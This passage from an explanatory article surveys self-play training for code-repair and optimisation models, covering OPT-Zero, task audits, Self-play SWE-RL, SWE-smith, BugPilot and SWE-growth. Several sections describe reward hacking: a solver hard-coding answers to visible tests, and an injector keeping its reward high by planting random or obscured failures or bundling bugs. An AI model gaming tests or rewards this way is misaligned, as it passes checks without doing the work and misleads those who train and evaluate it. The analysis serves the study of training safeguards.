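| Training on the 274 original tasks | 11.0% | 11.0% |
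| Self-play | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| Self-play, training on unchecked solutions | 11.3% | 7.8% |

Without verification, the solver learned from all its attempts, including the wrong ones, and the new tasks brought no clear benefit over training on the original ones.

If the solver sees the exact rule for judging answers, as in the programming puzzles of Haluptzok and colleagues, the task's statement can't differ from that rule, but the task can still be useless. Wilf and colleagues illustrate specifications with a sorting task whose postcondition, as they describe it, is that the result is sorted. A specification that required nothing more would accept a program that always returned an empty list. If no input can satisfy the precondition, every program meets the specification because there is nothing to check. If a developer later added an English description to a task defined this way, the description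 could again differ in meaning from the specification.

### An exact solver and a story in words

In OPT-Zero, the system in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, the proposer writes a mathematical model, code, and a story that describes the problem in English. The system gives the story to its solver. To find the expected answer, it reads the variables, objective and constraints from the mathematical model and passes them to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program.

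This computation doesn't use the proposer's code, so a bug in the code can't change the expected answer. If the mathematical model has no solution or no finite best value, the proposer gets no reward. If its code gives a value more than 1 percent away from Gurobi's, the system multiplies the reward by 0.3. These checks catch impossible problems and coding mistakes, but they don't test whether the mathematical model matches the story.

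Only the instruction in the proposer's prompt and the rule that discards a problem after eight failed attempts encourage a match between the story and the mathematics. Over the whole run, 55.7 percent of the problems that Gurobi could solve failed all eight attempts. Some of those problems may have been too hard, so the figure doesn't measure how often the story and the mathematics disagreed.

The training raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 68.4 to 90.3 percent on 1,492 benchmark problems from outside the system. This suggests that the surviving stories were good enough to learn from, although a model can learn a lot from a collection that contains some mistakes.

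When the researchers removed the proposer's code and the reward for correct code, accuracy fell by 3.2 points, to 87.1 percent. The drop doesn't isolate the value of checking the code, because the model also lost practice in writing it. Gurobi, the exact solver, supplied the expected answers in both versions, so the comparison doesn't measure its value either.

### What a sample audit can show

A person can compare the task's wording with the program directly, but doing this for every task in a large set takes too long. Expert review in *VeriContest* took about seven minutes per problem. At that rate, one reviewer would need about 35 hours for 300 tasks and more than 11,000 hours for 100,000.

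A random sample can still limit how many faulty tasks the whole collection is likely to contain. If a share p of the tasks is faulty, the chance that n randomly drawn tasks are all sound is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 300, this is 4.9 percent. If reviewers find no faults in 300 tasks, they can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. A convenient approximation for the limit after a clean sample is 3/n. A single fault raises the limit by about half:

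| Tasks reviewed | Limit with no faults found | Limit with one fault found |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every fault in the sample. If they notice only half, a clean sample of 300 limits the error rate to about 2 percent. It is plausible that reviewers would miss that many. In *VeriContest*, the experts' main review found 45 faulty specifications, and the wrong outputs later exposed 60 more. Formal specifications are harder to read than most English problem statements, but reviewers can easily overlook a missing case in either.

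A second reviewer helps find faults. Two experts independently examined the 152 postconditions that Post2Exe couldn't convert and initially disagreed on 21. Discussing those cases revealed ten of the 13 faults that this review found. A single reviewer would probably have missed some of the ten.

Language models aren't an obvious substitute for the reviewers. When Zhou and colleagues asked for ratings of problem quality, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 largely agreed with each other (correlation 0.72), as did the human experts (0.71), but the correlation between o3 and the experts was only 0.07. Models may do better at finding faults, since correctness is less subjective than quality, but their agreement with one another is poor evidence that people would agree with them.

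Even a clean audit doesn't identify the remaining faulty tasks. At an error rate of 1 percent, a collection of 100,000 tasks would still contain 1,000 faulty ones. The audit's upper limit on the error rate also applies only to the collection the reviewers sampled. In self-play, the proposer keeps changing and may receive more reward for misstated tasks, so an audit from early in training is weak evidence about the tasks the proposer writes later. Reviewers would need to draw new samples as training continues, preferably from tasks that have passed every filter and are about to reach the solver.

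## Injected bugs graded against the original repository

Software that people have written, tested and used can replace a model-written reference program. A model injects bugs into a working project, and a solver has to fix them. The system accepts the fix if tests that passed before the bugs were injected pass again.

Suppose a project has a function that finds the second largest distinct value with `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, and a test that expects 3 for [3, 5, 5]. A model replaces the line with `sorted(xs)[-2]`, so the function returns 5 and the test fails. In earlier examples, this faulty line supplied the expected outputs, so a solver that returned 3 failed. Here, to pass the test, the solver has to repair the line so that the function returns 3.

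The expected output now has two sources that agree. A developer wrote 3 in the test, and the original code returns 3 when the system runs it. A wrong value goes undetected only if the test and the code share the mistake. Every task also has a solution, because removing the injected bug restores the original code, whereas a newly invented problem may not have one.

### The five files that define a bug

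*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, which Wei and colleagues released in December 2025, builds self-play on this idea. One model plays both roles. As proposer, here called the injector, it damages a project, and as solver it repairs the damage. The system gives the injector a packaged copy of the project with all the software it needs to run. It doesn't say which programming language the project uses or how to run its tests. The injector finds this out with a command line and an editor, then submits five files:

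| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| Test script | Commands that run a chosen set of tests |
| Test file list | The test files that the system restores before scoring |
| Test parser | A program that turns the test output into a list of passes and failures |
| Bug patch | The changes that damage the code |
| Test-weakening patch | Changes that delete or loosen tests that would reveal the damage |

The test-weakening patch hides some tests, which makes the situation more realistic because bugs in real software have often slipped past the existing tests. The reversed patch serves as the problem statement, since it shows which tests the repaired code must pass.

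The prompts suggest that the injector delete large pieces of code or undo earlier fixes found in the project's version history. Either way, the injector must leave the project able to run, so that the solver faces a fault in behaviour and not just a syntax error.

### Checking that the damage matters

The system runs several checks before giving a bug to the solver. The script must produce a minimum number of passing tests on the original code. The bug patch must change a minimum number of code files and make enough of those tests fail. The weakening patch must then hide at least some of the failures. The injector is also prompted to leave out any test that already fails on the original code.

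A further check asks whether every damaged file matters. The system restores one file at a time, leaves the others damaged, and requires at least one failing test to pass. Suppose the bug patch damages files A and B:

| | Test of A | Test of B | Test that needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both files damaged | fails | fails | fails |
| Only A restored | passes | fails | fails |
| Only B restored | fails | passes | fails |

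Restoring either file makes a failing test pass, so this bug is valid. If the project had only the test that needs both files, restoring one file would not make it pass, and the system would reject the bug even though both files matter. The check therefore rejects some bugs whose parts depend closely on each other.

It also works on whole files, not individual changes. If file A contains two harmful changes and the tests detect only one, the file still passes. A solver can then earn the full reward without repairing the other change.

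### What the solver sees

To prepare the task, the system applies the bug patch and the weakening patch to the original project. It also deletes the version history because it contains the correct code. The solver receives the damaged project and the reversed weakening patch, with a standard message saying that the code doesn't pass these improved tests and needs fixing.

When the solver submits a repair, the system applies it to the damaged project and restores the listed test files from the original, so the solver cannot succeed by editing those tests. The solver earns 1 if all specified tests pass and −1 otherwise.

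A failed repair can become a new task, where the solver starts from the damaged project plus the failed attempt. Wei and colleagues call this a higher-order bug and compare it to mistakes developers make while writing code. They stop after one round because further rounds would probably repeat existing bugs.

The solver can read the tests, so a mismatch between the task and its scoring is unlikely, much as in a deduction task, where the solver can read the program. But no tests are hidden, so the solver could hard-code answers to them. In the second-largest example, it could add `if xs == [3, 5, 5]: return 3` and pass if no other test contained a repeated maximum. Wei and colleagues didn't observe such behaviour, but they list it as a risk and suggest keeping some tests private.

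### How the injector could exploit its reward

The injector's reward depends on the solve rate s, typically over eight attempts:

- −1 if the bug fails the checks
- −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

A bug that the solver fixes in two of eight attempts has s = 0.25 and earns 1 − 1.8 × 0.25 = 0.55. One that it fixes in five of eight earns −0.125.

For valid tasks, this reward is 1.8 times the Absolute Zero Reasoner's reward, minus 0.8. The average reward therefore still peaks at a true solve rate of about 26 percent, where it is 0.37. The main difference is that an invalid proposal scores only 0.2 less than a valid but useless one, compared with 1 less in the Absolute Zero Reasoner.

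In an appendix, Wei and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable injector could keep its reward high while the solver learned nothing useful. If the injector controlled the tests, it could make them fail at random, as described earlier. Choosing the tests in advance wouldn't solve the problem, because the injector could put the random failure in the code and make the whole project too confusing for the solver to find it. The solver couldn't fix the fault, so its success rate would stay at the level the injector had set.

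An injector with less freedom could adjust the difficulty of one narrow kind of task. If the solver struggled with long multiplication, the injector could keep adding digits as the solver improved. It could also combine several bugs into one task. If the solver fixes each of four independent bugs 70 percent of the time, it fixes all four 0.7⁴ = 24 percent of the time. That is close to the ideal rate, even if the solver learns nothing new from any of them.

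Wei and colleagues doubt that a model unaware of its training setup would devise the most elaborate version. But training could reinforce smaller steps in that direction, such as code that is slightly harder to read. They recommend using varied real projects, keeping the injector close to its original instructions, and limiting how far self-play goes.

A simpler reward may avoid part of the problem, because it would give the injector no incentive to control the solve rate. When the researchers gave the injector 1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one, the trained model did almost as well. They suspect that a solve rate from a few attempts is too noisy to teach the injector what makes a good bug.

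### What training on real projects gained

Wei and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Code World Model, an open model from Meta, for 150 steps, and its score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro. They estimate the standard error of a comparison on SWE-bench Verified at about 2 points, so random variation in the evaluation is unlikely to explain that gain. OpenAI's audits found many faulty tasks in both benchmarks, but all the models compared were tested on the same tasks. The benchmarks describe problems in words and the self-play tasks never did, so the model learned something from self-play that carried over to a different kind of task.

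They also trained the same starting model on the same projects with issue descriptions and tests that people had written or curated. Self-play scored higher on both benchmarks throughout training. But the injector kept producing new tasks, so this doesn't show that an injected bug is a better exercise than a real one. Training only the solver, on bugs saved from earlier self-play runs, also did worse than full self-play. Fresh tasks, or practice at making them, may account for much of the advantage.

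The solver's improvement also depended on the injector's instructions. When the prompt simply asked for bugs, the injector settled into one-line changes such as replacing `var = 0` with `var = 1`, and the solver improved least. The solver improved more when the prompt asked the injector to delete substantial code, and most when deletions were mixed with reversed historical changes.

Wei and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain why they start from real projects. A person who could interact only with a Python interpreter, as the Absolute Zero Reasoner does, would see only what programs return. They might learn every detail of Python but not the knowledge that real software contains, such as how developers organise a payment system or which mistakes they tend to make.

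The evidence on the Absolute Zero Reasoner is compatible with this argument, since its training seems mainly to have made models more reliable at what they could already do. However, Wei and colleagues didn't train one model both ways, so they haven't measured how much the real projects add. Their system also reached a limit when training became unstable and the model began to produce gibberish.

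### Large collections of injected bugs

In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) had already used injected bugs to build a fixed collection of 50,137 tasks from 128 Python projects. They ran each project's tests after every proposed change and kept the change if it broke at least one previously passing test. The collection cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of one researcher's time.

| How they made the bug | Changes that broke a test | Tasks |
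|---|---|---|
| Combine several bugs from one file or module | 96.9% | 10,092 |
| Ask a model to insert a bug | 56.0% | 17,887 |
| Edit automatically, for example by removing a loop | 40.2% | 15,641 |
| Ask a model to rewrite a function from its description | 35.0% | 4,173 |
| Ask a model to undo a past change | 33.8% | 2,344 |

About half of all the changes caused no test failures, either because no test covered the altered behaviour or because the change did no harm. The test results don't show which explanation applies to a given change.

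To compare the methods, excluding combined bugs, Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet repair the bugs, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on 507 successful repairs from each method. The model solved 5.7 percent of SWE-bench Verified after training on repairs of deliberately inserted bugs, and between 8.6 and 9.2 percent with the other three methods. The reported uncertainties are 1.5 to 1.8 points, so only the score for deliberately inserted bugs is clearly lower than the others.

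A function that a model rewrites badly contains an accidental mistake. Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, extended this idea by asking a coding agent to add a feature to a project without disturbing what already worked. If an existing test failed afterwards, the result became a bug-fixing task. For comparison, they also asked the agent to break things on purpose. They then gave a 32-billion-parameter model extra training on about 1,200 repairs of each kind:

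| | SWE-smith | Agent's deliberate bugs | Agent's accidental bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed, on average | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Bugs that Claude Sonnet 4 fixed | 65.9% | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified after extra training | 50.5% | 49.9% | 51.9% |

The model had scored 49.9 percent before the extra training. The accidental bugs were harder and more evenly spread across types, closer to the faults in real projects. Training on them gave a score 1.4 points higher than training on SWE-smith, a difference of seven problems out of 500, averaged over three runs of the benchmark. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the same kind of extra training lowered the score slightly, from 41.1 to 40.4 percent, so it is unclear how much more useful accidental bugs are.

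Asking for a feature also changes what counts as a repair. The failing test predates the feature, so a solver could presumably pass it by deleting the feature. Detecting this would require another test for the new behaviour.

The evidence on real and injected bugs also conflicts. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) ran the same training procedure on SWE-smith and on SWE-Gym, a much smaller collection of 2,400 real tasks. SWE-smith gave slightly worse results. The paper concludes that real data is inherently more effective, which is a strong claim to base on such a small difference. Yang and colleagues had earlier found that 500 repairs from SWE-smith led to a score about 8 points higher than a similar number from SWE-Gym, but the models they compared used different agent software.

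### Bugs that nobody would write

Tests can show that a change breaks something, but not whether anyone would plausibly make that mistake. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) studied how this limitation affects self-play on short Python functions. Their generator could edit a correct function in any way, as long as the result ran and failed at least one test. The solver got better at fixing the generator's bugs, but on separate bugs from people and other models, it improved at first and then got worse, especially on bugs that people had written or edited.

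To counter this drift, they collected 900 reference bugs. The generator earned a bonus when its edits resembled them, as measured by a model that converts code into lists of numbers for comparison. The solver also practised on the reference bugs directly. The table shows how many held-out bugs it fixed on 127 tasks, with a different version of each task for every source of bugs:

| Source of the bugs | Ordinary self-play | With reference bugs |
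|---|---|---|
| People | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| Model drafts that people edited | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.6% | 21.3% |
| Average | 29.1% | 36.1% |

Most of the gain came from bugs that models made while trying to write correct code. On bugs that people wrote, the difference was only about two tasks. Using the bonus or the practice alone raised the average to at most 30.9 percent, so the two seem to work much better together.

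The experiment doesn't show that Self-play SWE-RL has the same problem, since its injector works on whole projects and follows more specific instructions. But a bug can have reliable tests and still be too unrealistic to be good practice for repairing ordinary software.

### Bugs the solver can't learn from

*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) injected bugs into projects where a developer's patch had already resolved an issue. The issue's tests failed before that patch and passed after it, which is good evidence that they detect a real fault. Each injected bug had to make those tests fail again without breaking a specified set of other tests. Even a valid, realistic bug may be too hard.

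The solver made four attempts at each of 63 bugs. All four failed on 47 bugs and all four succeeded on three, leaving 13 with mixed results. Training methods that compare several attempts at the same task get a signal only from mixed results, so about four fifths of the valid bugs provided no training signal.

Liang and colleagues used a stronger model as a teacher, which fixed 17 of the 47 bugs at least once in four attempts. Their full method first trains the solver to imitate the teacher's successful repairs, then uses reinforcement learning on bugs with mixed results that the teacher fixes more often than the solver.

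Starting from 101 resolved issues, Liang and colleagues raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from 27.7 to 31.7 percent on SWE-bench Pro. Their version of Self-play SWE-RL, which had no teacher, reached 29.1 percent. That gain of 1.4 points is far below the 7.8 that Wei and colleagues reported, but Liang and colleagues used a different model and much less training, with only nine reinforcement learning updates in one round of their own method, so the result is hardly a failed replication. Training the model only to imitate a teacher on about 6,800 tasks reached 30.8 percent, so access to a stronger model may explain much of their method's improvement on this benchmark.

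### Words or tests

Wei and colleagues use tests to describe bugs because they had no reliable way to judge a written description automatically. They tried having the model write issue reports, but the reports often copied the tests, made little sense or converged on the same pattern. The researchers blame the model's limited writing ability and a reward that gave it little guidance on quality.

Yang and colleagues give a model the code change, the test results and the source of one failing test, and have it write a report in the style of a user or developer. Training on 259 examples of each kind led to scores on SWE-bench Verified of 7.7 percent with these reports, 7.8 percent with the original human reports, and 7.3 percent when the solver got a failing test instead. The differences are within the uncertainty, so this small experiment can't show which is best.

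After training on written reports, the solver tried to reproduce the bug in 379 of 500 benchmark problems, compared with only 127 after training with the test visible. In the second case, it had learned to expect someone else to supply a test. Showing the tests prevents a misleading report from causing a false rejection, but it also gives the solver no practice in working out what a report means.

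### When the original is a poor reference

The original code can be wrong. Before making their benchmark, Choi and colleagues found that 26 of 1,140 reference solutions, or 2.3 percent, failed their own tests. SWE-smith accepts a project if more than 80 percent of its tests pass, so some tests may fail even before a bug is injected. Using only tests that pass on the original code removes these failures, but it doesn't catch a mistake that the code and the test share.

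Such mistakes can arise when a developer runs the code and copies its output into the test. Suppose a function is meant to return the second largest distinct value in a list, but the original code is `sorted(xs)[-2]`. For [3, 5, 5] it returns 5 instead of 3, and the developer records 5 as the expected answer. If an injector deletes the function, a solver that writes a correct version will fail the test. In Self-play SWE-RL, the solver could read the test and return 5, and training would reward it for reproducing the fault. In SWE-smith, it might see only a report that asks for the second largest distinct value.

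Incomplete tests can make the system discard real bugs and reward wrong fixes. If the original is correct but its only test uses [1, 2, 3], the test still passes after `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` is changed to `sorted(xs)[-2]`, so the system discards a real bug. If the injector deletes the whole function instead, the test fails and the task is valid, but a solver that writes `sorted(xs)[-2]` earns the full reward. Large deletions probably make such false acceptances more common, because the solver has to rebuild more behaviour that no test covers, but they worked better in training than one-line changes.

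A change can fail a test without being a fault. When a model rewrites a function from its description, the new function may match the description and still fail a test that checks a detail the description leaves out. The system then records a correct program as a bug and gives it to a solver to repair.

The same strictness can reject a valid repair. A typical SWE-smith task breaks six tests, but the model that writes the report is given the source of only one, so the report may omit a detail that another test requires. OpenAI's audits found many such omissions in tasks from real projects. The risk may be smaller for injected bugs, because a careful solver can infer the original names and formats from the rest of the project. But a repair with a different error message or order of results can still fail, even if every user would accept it.
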